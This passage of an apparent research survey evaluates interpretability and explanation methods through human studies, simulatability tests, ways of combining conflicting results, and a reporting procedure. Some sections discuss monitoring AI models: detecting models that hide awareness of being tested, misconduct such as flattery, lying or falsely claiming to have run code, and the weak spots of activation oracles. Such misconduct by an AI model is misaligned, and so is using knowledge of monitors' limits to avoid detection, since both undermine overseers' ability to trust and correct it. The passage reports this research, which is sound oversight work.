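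According to the researchers, the overall result occurs because the tools usually describe both the feature that the edit changes and the behaviour, but almost never connect them. A judge model found that the NLA's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues were more common, but they mostly repeated information already available to the predictor in the transcript. Adding them to its predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001.

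Similar tools have helped in auditing games, possibly because a planted quirk often appears in the activations as something that doesn't come from the conversation. If a model is hiding a secret word, for instance, an investigator can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the prompt. A natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, so its cause doesn't stand out in this way.

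The explanation is plausible, but the contrast it addresses is smaller than the researchers suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for reading activations helped on some planted quirks and hurt on others, and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit in *Pando*.

The tasks also differ because a CHIVE claim already names a possible cause. Tools that are no use for testing a hypothesis might still help people find one. The researchers doubt that they help much with this when the behaviour to be explained is specific. They took four published cases in which an NLA had revealed a cause, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. However, the test covered only four cases, and the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the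 descriptions.

The result covers only tools that read activations. CHIVE excludes steering, activation patching and all other interventions because the correct answer is the result of an intervention. A predictor that could edit the prompt would just run the experiment instead of predicting its result, and one that could change activations would come close to doing so. The study therefore provides no evidence against circuits that researchers have tested by ablation. It also omits gradient methods, which had performed best in *Pando*.

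### The objection that anyone could run the edited prompt

The researchers acknowledge that nobody needs a tool to predict the effect of renaming the parameters, because anyone who can run Gemma can rename them and see. An investigation costs about $2 in fees for the AI investigator and, for an ordinary fault, gives better evidence than any of the three tools.

The researchers reply that the test is a proxy. Interpretability tools are most valuable for questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test and did not say so. A tool's answers to those questions can't be checked, so the researchers score it on other questions about why a model did something, where the answer is known. A tool that fails on these deserves less trust on the harder questions.

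This argument is reasonable, but it works better for causal questions, such as whether suspicion of a test caused an answer, because CHIVE claims are also causal. A tool that misses causal links might still correctly detect whether the model suspected a test. The NLA did often pick up the concepts involved in a behaviour.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has evidence closer to this second kind of question. It tested ways of detecting misconduct by Qwen3.6-27B, such as flattering the user, lying under pressure or claiming to have run code. An activation oracle again did no better than a model reading the transcript. Its average AUROC was 0.796, while a more capable outside model that saw only the transcript scored 0.828.

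The best detector in that study, with a score of 0.907, was an "observer", a separate role within Qwen that the researchers trained to answer questions about the model's conduct. Two larger models with the same training scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that the observer has access to internal information that outsiders lack. But the outside reader scored well above both larger models without this training, so they may have been poor monitors. The CHIVE researchers ran a more balanced comparison, in which each of two models learned to predict both itself and the other. Neither had an advantage in predicting itself.

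### Whether explanations help people

An explanation that helps a person predict a model's behaviour may not help an AI predictor, and vice versa. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods on 32 trained undergraduates. The models being explained either classified film reviews as positive or negative, or used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned over $50,000.

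In one test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they predicted how the model would respond to an altered version of a case they could see. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so students could not do well just by giving the correct answer.

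Only two improvements were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the table data by 11 points, from about 71%. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised accuracy on altered inputs by 10 points, from about 63%. Both results are uncertain, because Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons and about one would pass the usual threshold by chance.

In one failure, the model had rated a review positive, and a method that looks for decisive words returned only "bittersweet". This explanation gave a condition under which the model would answer "positive", but did not cover what would happen without that word. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet", the model switched to "negative", and only 7 of 13 responses predicted this correctly.

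Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 online participants. Participants learned from examples with or without attribution maps, then predicted an image classifier's answers on new images. Each person was tested in only one condition, because someone who does the test twice may improve through practice. The utility score is accuracy with the maps divided by accuracy without them, so a score of 1 means the maps gave no benefit.

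| Method | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Photos, half misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The wolf classifier relied on the background, such as snow, and a map can show this quickly. With Grad-CAM, average accuracy rose from about 62% to 82%. No method helped in the photo task, where participants had to work out why a good classifier fails. Colin and colleagues name SmoothGrad as the most useful method, although Grad-CAM has a higher simple average across the three tasks (1.11 versus 1.09).

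Text has been harder. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit examples and watch the model's predictions and explanations change. They still predicted the model's outputs on new examples only slightly better than chance, and explanations did not improve their accuracy, even for simple linear models.

The newer studies are not much more encouraging. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered questions. When participants also saw GPT-4's own explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, which is worrying for anyone who relies on such explanations.

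Sparse autoencoder features have also had mixed results when people use them. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 32 volunteers used descriptions based on features to tell whether a model had written a text early or late in training. Most of these descriptions improved accuracy, but one, about diplomacy in foreign languages, lowered it by 28%. The paper concludes that features can be interesting but hard to use. The 277 responses were spread over 18 descriptions, so the result for any single description is very uncertain.

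### Whether automatic scores forecast that help

Studies with people are slow and expensive, but a high faithfulness score is no substitute for one. Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness scores they tested appeared to predict when an attribution method would help people. Measures of how complex an attribution map looks, or how hard it is to tell what it highlights, did better. Faithfulness scores still have some value, since an explanation can be faithful without being useful.

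People's opinions of an explanation are also an unreliable guide to its quality. In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model's behaviour better with explanations they rated higher. The students rated a combination of several methods among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions.

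Another option is to replace the person with a language model. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model reads a description of the task, studies examples with or without explanations, and then predicts the answers of the model being explained. Sun uses a trained model in a similar way and relies on an earlier finding that simulatability correlates with people's evaluations of an explanation's usefulness. But if those evaluations are opinions, Hase and Bansal's result suggests that they may not reflect how much an explanation helps.

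*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the main pattern of the *ConSim* results and found two ways to score well without a good explanation. When the class names are visible, the language model can do the task itself. The explained model was wrong on half of the test cases, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators given the class names but no explanation scored above 0.7, so they must have matched at least 40% of the model's errors. Adding explanations changed their predictions very little.

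*ConSim* tries to prevent this by renaming the classes "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately empty explanation that only names the predicted class, such as "surgeon". It beat every real method because it revealed which profession "Class_0" stood for. They recommend using this explanation as a control, using several simulators, and testing more cases where the explained model is wrong.

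An explanation can seem helpful or harmful depending on the simulator. The CHIVE researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five simulators. The explanations helped the weaker simulators. The stronger ones already predicted well from the transcript, and the explanations misled them with confident, specific and often wrong details.

Hong and Roth also compared people with language models. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker model, about 15 for a stronger one and 2 for people. These figures are not directly comparable because the people saw explanations only from GPT-4, while the language models judged explanations from three systems. The language models could also apparently decline to guess, which would have lowered their accuracy before they saw any explanation. Even on the questions that people answered, the language model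 made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, which is not much better than chance for yes-or-no predictions.

### Interpretability evidence in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. According to *Would this change your answer?*, Anthropic used interpretability tools in its cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) to investigate questions with no known answer. These include whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so, was reasoning about the system that graded it, or had negative emotions that it did not express. Most of these examples come with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

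The caveats are appropriate, but a reader also needs to know how often such evidence is wrong. CHIVE gives a rough indication for NLAs. A judge model that did not know the right answers found at least one supporting clue in the NLA's output for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Someone who thought a claim was 50% likely to be true and then saw a clue should raise that probability only to 61%, which is 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.30). An apt-sounding description of an activation might seem much more convincing than that. The figure comes from questions about causes in Gemma, so it may not apply to a claim about whether Mythos 5 suspected a test. It is still a good reason not to treat a few striking examples as strong evidence.

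*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that current activation oracles hallucinate and give vague answers. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may recover the text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the transcript could. The paper's improved training made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

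One way to support a claim in a system card would be to test the same tool on a model whose state is known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this with a model built for the purpose. The researchers give an oracle activations from three depths of the network and ask it whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. They ask in both orders and average the results, because an oracle may be biased towards whichever option comes last. A tool that failed this test would be hard to trust on a real model, but success would be weaker evidence because the test model's belief was planted.

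## Combining the results and reporting a verdict

After running several tests, an evaluator usually has scores that favour different methods and explanations that only partly match. Agreement among most of the methods is good evidence only if they would not all make the same mistake.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose a model's output depends mainly on one of ten features, and two methods each name that feature with probability 0.6 (all numbers invented). If their errors are independent and evenly spread over the nine wrong features, then:

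- both are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- both name the same wrong feature with probability 0.4 × 0.4 / 9, or about 0.018

The methods agree in about 38% of cases, and when they agree, they are right with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.018), or about 95%. If they instead always make the same errors, they agree every time but are right only 60% of the time, so the second method adds no information.

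Most real pairs probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If the two methods behave identically in half of cases and independently in the other half, they are right 70% of the time when they agree. Even if the methods err independently, the figure is only 69% when every error falls on the same wrong feature, such as one with unusually large values.

When the two methods disagree in the independent case, each is right only 39% of the time, and neither is right 23% of the time. Someone who settles the disagreement by choosing their preferred method should therefore trust it less than they did before running the second one.

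Evaluators rarely know how much two methods' errors overlap, but methods that share a calculation may also share errors. For example, SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, so its agreement with the plain gradient is weak evidence that either is right. Evaluators could estimate the overlap on models with planted answers by counting how often both methods identify the same wrong feature, although the overlap might differ for natural behaviour.

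### Averaging scores and ranks

The simplest way to combine conflicting scores is to average them, but this requires choosing weights. In this invented example, higher scores are better, and method C returns the same short list of features for every model and input.

| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Simplicity | Equal weights | 50% on faithfulness | 80% on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
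| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

A different method wins under each set of weights. With equal weights the winner is C, which ignores the model altogether.

The scores also need a common scale. One standard procedure gives the worst method 0 and the best method 1 on each score, but this makes every result depend on which methods are in the comparison. Suppose an evaluator compares only A and B on faithfulness and stability, and each is better on one. Each gets one 1 and one 0, so they tie. Adding C can give B 0.67 on both scores and put it ahead of A, which averages 0.5, even though neither A nor B has changed.

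Averaging ranks avoids the problem of scale but discards the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 0.801, 0.800 and 0.799 produce the same ranks as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for models that process documents, ranks the methods for each combination of dataset and model, then averages the ranks. One of its metrics gave nearly identical raw scores to all but two methods, so ranks on that metric may exaggerate trivial differences. *DocXEval* also uses the Friedman test, which checks whether methods differ more consistently across settings than chance would predict. Even a tiny difference can pass this test if it recurs in every setting, so readers also need the raw scores.

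Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, merge the explanations themselves. For each prediction, they score LIME, SHAP and Anchor (which returns a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction) on faithfulness, stability and complexity. They then convert each method's scores into a weight. One of the formulas they recommend is

weight = distance from worst / (distance from best + distance from worst)

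Here "best" and "worst" are imaginary methods with the best and worst observed value on every score. A feature earns 1 point for being first in a method's ranking, 1/4 for second and 1/9 for third, with each of these points multiplied by that method's weight. Each feature's total across methods determines its place in the merged ranking.

Their main goal is only to keep the merged explanation from having the worst value on any score. This may protect users from one very bad method, but it may be unclear what the merged ranking measures. For example, if the methods use different reference inputs, it is hard to say what the real input is being compared with.

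### Setting minimum requirements first

An evaluator can set minimum requirements instead of averaging scores. This means deciding which flaws would make an explanation unusable, rejecting the methods that have them, and ranking the rest by what the user needs. In the table above, a minimum faithfulness of 0.6 rules out C, however stable it is. A developer debugging a model would then choose A for its faithfulness, while a lender that must give similar applicants similar reasons would choose B. The evaluator might also require methods to beat a randomised control and a simple baseline.

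The minimums are also judgements, and a method that scores 0.59 may be no worse than one that scores 0.61. But it is easier to debate whether 0.6 is faithful enough than whether a weight should be 37%. Minimums also allow every method to fail, whereas an average always produces a winner.

The evaluator still has to choose a faithfulness score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that existing scores test different claims, so the choice should depend on the information the explanation gives its reader. They apply this to the notices in which US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with Shapley values, using an approved applicant as the reference.

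Shanklin and colleagues see good reason to choose a reference applicant close to the approval line, because the notice should show people where they fell short. The official interpretation of the regulation gives a similar comparison as an example. The bank's researchers allowed for such a reference, but used a much stronger applicant in their illustration.

It is less clear how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 on their own. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice that lists two reasons names missed payments and inquiries.

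| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if this factor alone is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy credit use | 2 | 4 |

If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, she would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help her more than correcting either factor in the notice. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the same problem as occlusion: if either of two bad factors is enough to cause a penalty, neither is counted as a cause. Shanklin and colleagues don't choose between the scores, but recommend that evaluators report which one they used and why it suits the purpose.

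### Combining circuit-finding methods

Researchers can also try to reduce disagreement by combining methods into an ensemble, in the hope that their errors cancel out. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, entered three ensembles in the 2025 competition. One averaged the edge scores from three variants of edge attribution patching (EAP). Another used EAP-IG-inputs scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. The last averaged the scores from all four methods. These are the average results over three combinations of model and task, on the private test data:

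| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs alone | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three EAP variants | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge pruning started from EAP-IG-inputs | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging three similar methods produced no overall gain. It raised CPR on the apple-sentence task in both models but lowered it from 1.15 to 0.79 on multiple-choice questions. Adding edge pruning, which works differently, helped, but edge pruning alone accounts for two thirds of the improvement over EAP-IG-inputs (0.16 of 0.24). These results are therefore only weak evidence that averaging cancels errors.

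The full ensemble found circuits that favour the right answer more strongly, but its CMD was no better than that of EAP-IG-inputs, so the circuits did not match the model's behaviour more closely. The researchers had also tuned edge pruning to improve CPR and CMD on separate validation data. The higher scores are a success on the benchmark but not independent evidence that the circuits are correct.

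### Training a model so that explanations agree

Another option is to change the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between explanations

Here λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the importance of agreement. Disagreement was based on the correlations between the plain gradient and integrated gradients, using both raw scores and ranks.

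On housing data, with λ at 0.5, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy generally fell as agreement rose, but the networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets tested. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

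Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that could not help with prediction, to test whether the explanations had become uninformative. On the electricity data, LIME's top five features included a random one in 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement. Five features chosen at random would have included one over 98% of the time.

The networks also became more nearly linear. This helps explain the agreement, since a linear model has the same gradient everywhere and the average gradient along a path therefore equals the gradient at its end. Linearity does not fully explain it, however, because weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also made the networks more linear but barely improved agreement.

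The main objection is that methods can agree and still be wrong. The test with random features shows that the explanations can distinguish useful features from useless ones, but not that they rank the useful ones correctly. Schwarzschild and colleagues themselves say that consensus does not inherently make a model more interpretable. Training for agreement also makes agreement weaker evidence of accuracy, because the methods may agree as a result of the training rather than because both are right.

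The retrained network is also a different model, so its explanations cannot show why the old one refused an applicant. Consensus training makes more sense before a model is in use, when a developer may accept slightly lower accuracy in return for explanations that depend less on the choice of method.

### A procedure for reporting results

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a workflow for reporting interpretability results, and Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Together with recent work on running many analyses of the same data, their advice suggests five steps:

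1. State the claim and the question it answers.
2. Fix the analysis in advance.
3. Run every defensible setting.
4. Report the uncertainty and the controls.
5. Say what would refute the claim.

The claim should specify the behaviour, the inputs it covers, and whether it describes a pattern, predicts new behaviour or identifies a cause. Asking a narrower question does not help to single out one explanation, because any explanation that fits all the tests perfectly will still fit when some are removed, and others may then fit too.

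Mahale's study of GPT-2 small is a good model for fixing an analysis in advance. Mahale set the thresholds and drafted two abstracts before the main experiment, so that neither outcome could be written up as a surprise. Mahale also kept a dated log of every departure from the plan, noting whether it came before or after seeing the affected result. Mahale had predicted that claims from discovered circuits would be about as unstable as claims from random ones, and the paper reports this hypothesis as rejected. Exploratory work doesn't need a plan fixed in advance, since its purpose is to find hypotheses, but researchers should then test those hypotheses separately.

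Social scientists call the third step multiverse analysis. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents that tested the same hypothesis on the same data chose different defensible analyses and reached different conclusions. Explicit encouragement could steer those conclusions. An evaluator who reports only one setting may have chosen a favourable one, even unintentionally. The flip rate and modal share are convenient summaries of how much the claim changes across settings.

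*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends including only analyses whose causal assumptions someone is prepared to defend, so "every defensible setting" can exclude some settings that the software offers. The paper applied this rule to three well-known examples from social science. One finding still looked fragile, another's instability came from indefensible analyses, and the rule reversed the verdict that the third was fragile. In a circuit study, researchers could likewise leave out zero ablation if nobody will argue that zero is a sensible replacement value.

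For the fourth step, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting how well the explanation fits and how much it varies across seeds, data and settings. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one. This need not take much compute, even for a large model, because researchers can reuse saved activations when they resample the data, and some controls, such as shuffled labels, need at most one extra run of the model.

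Lee and colleagues use machine translation to show why a claim needs a test that could refute it. Spanish marks gender, so a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" has to choose a masculine or feminine form. Suppose all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, and one neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest a bias, or it might detect men. Both explanations fit the training data, so repeating the experiment on similar sentences would not distinguish them. A sentence about a male nurse would, because the neuron should be active only if it detects men.

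### A verdict of "not settled"

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant. KernelSHAP ranks missed payments as the most important factor, while occlusion ranks heavy credit use first. The lender wants to tell her that missed payments were the main reason. Its report might look like this (all details invented):

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Missed payments mattered more than any other factor in this refusal, compared with applicants just above the approval line |
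| Analysis fixed in advance | Rank the factors by Shapley value and by the effect of correcting each one alone. The claim is supported if missed payments come first in at least 80% of comparisons on both rankings |
| Settings | 20 approved applicants near the line, each used as the reference for both rankings |
| Results | Missed payments came first in 18 of 20 comparisons by Shapley value and 8 of 20 by single correction |
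| Uncertainty | 95% intervals of 68–99% and 19–64% |
| Control | None of 100 models with scrambled weights put missed payments first in 18 or more of the Shapley comparisons |
| Fit | Separate scores for each factor miss the model's risk score by 0.9 on average. Adding a joint score for credit history and credit use reduces the error to 0.1 |
| What would refute the claim | Missed payments come first in at most 20% of comparisons on both rankings |
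| Verdict | Not settled |

Pooling the results would give 26 out of 40, or 65%, but would hide the reason for the verdict, which is that the answer depends on how the lender ranks the factors. The control makes it unlikely that the Shapley result comes from the method and the data alone, but it cannot show which ranking is right for the notice.

Adding more reference applicants would probably not settle the claim. The interval for single corrections ends at 64%, well below the 80% needed to support the claim, while the interval for Shapley values starts at 68%, well above the 20% needed to refute it. The lender first has to decide whether "main reason" means the largest share of the difference in risk or the factor whose correction would help most.

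The figures for fit suggest that credit history and credit use act together, as in Shanklin and colleagues' example. The lender noticed this only after seeing the results, so it should check the joint effect on a new set of approved applicants before presenting it as a finding. Until then, the notice can name missed payments, credit history and credit use without ranking them, so the applicant knows to check all three for errors. If she finds an error, the lender can correct the record and rerun the model.
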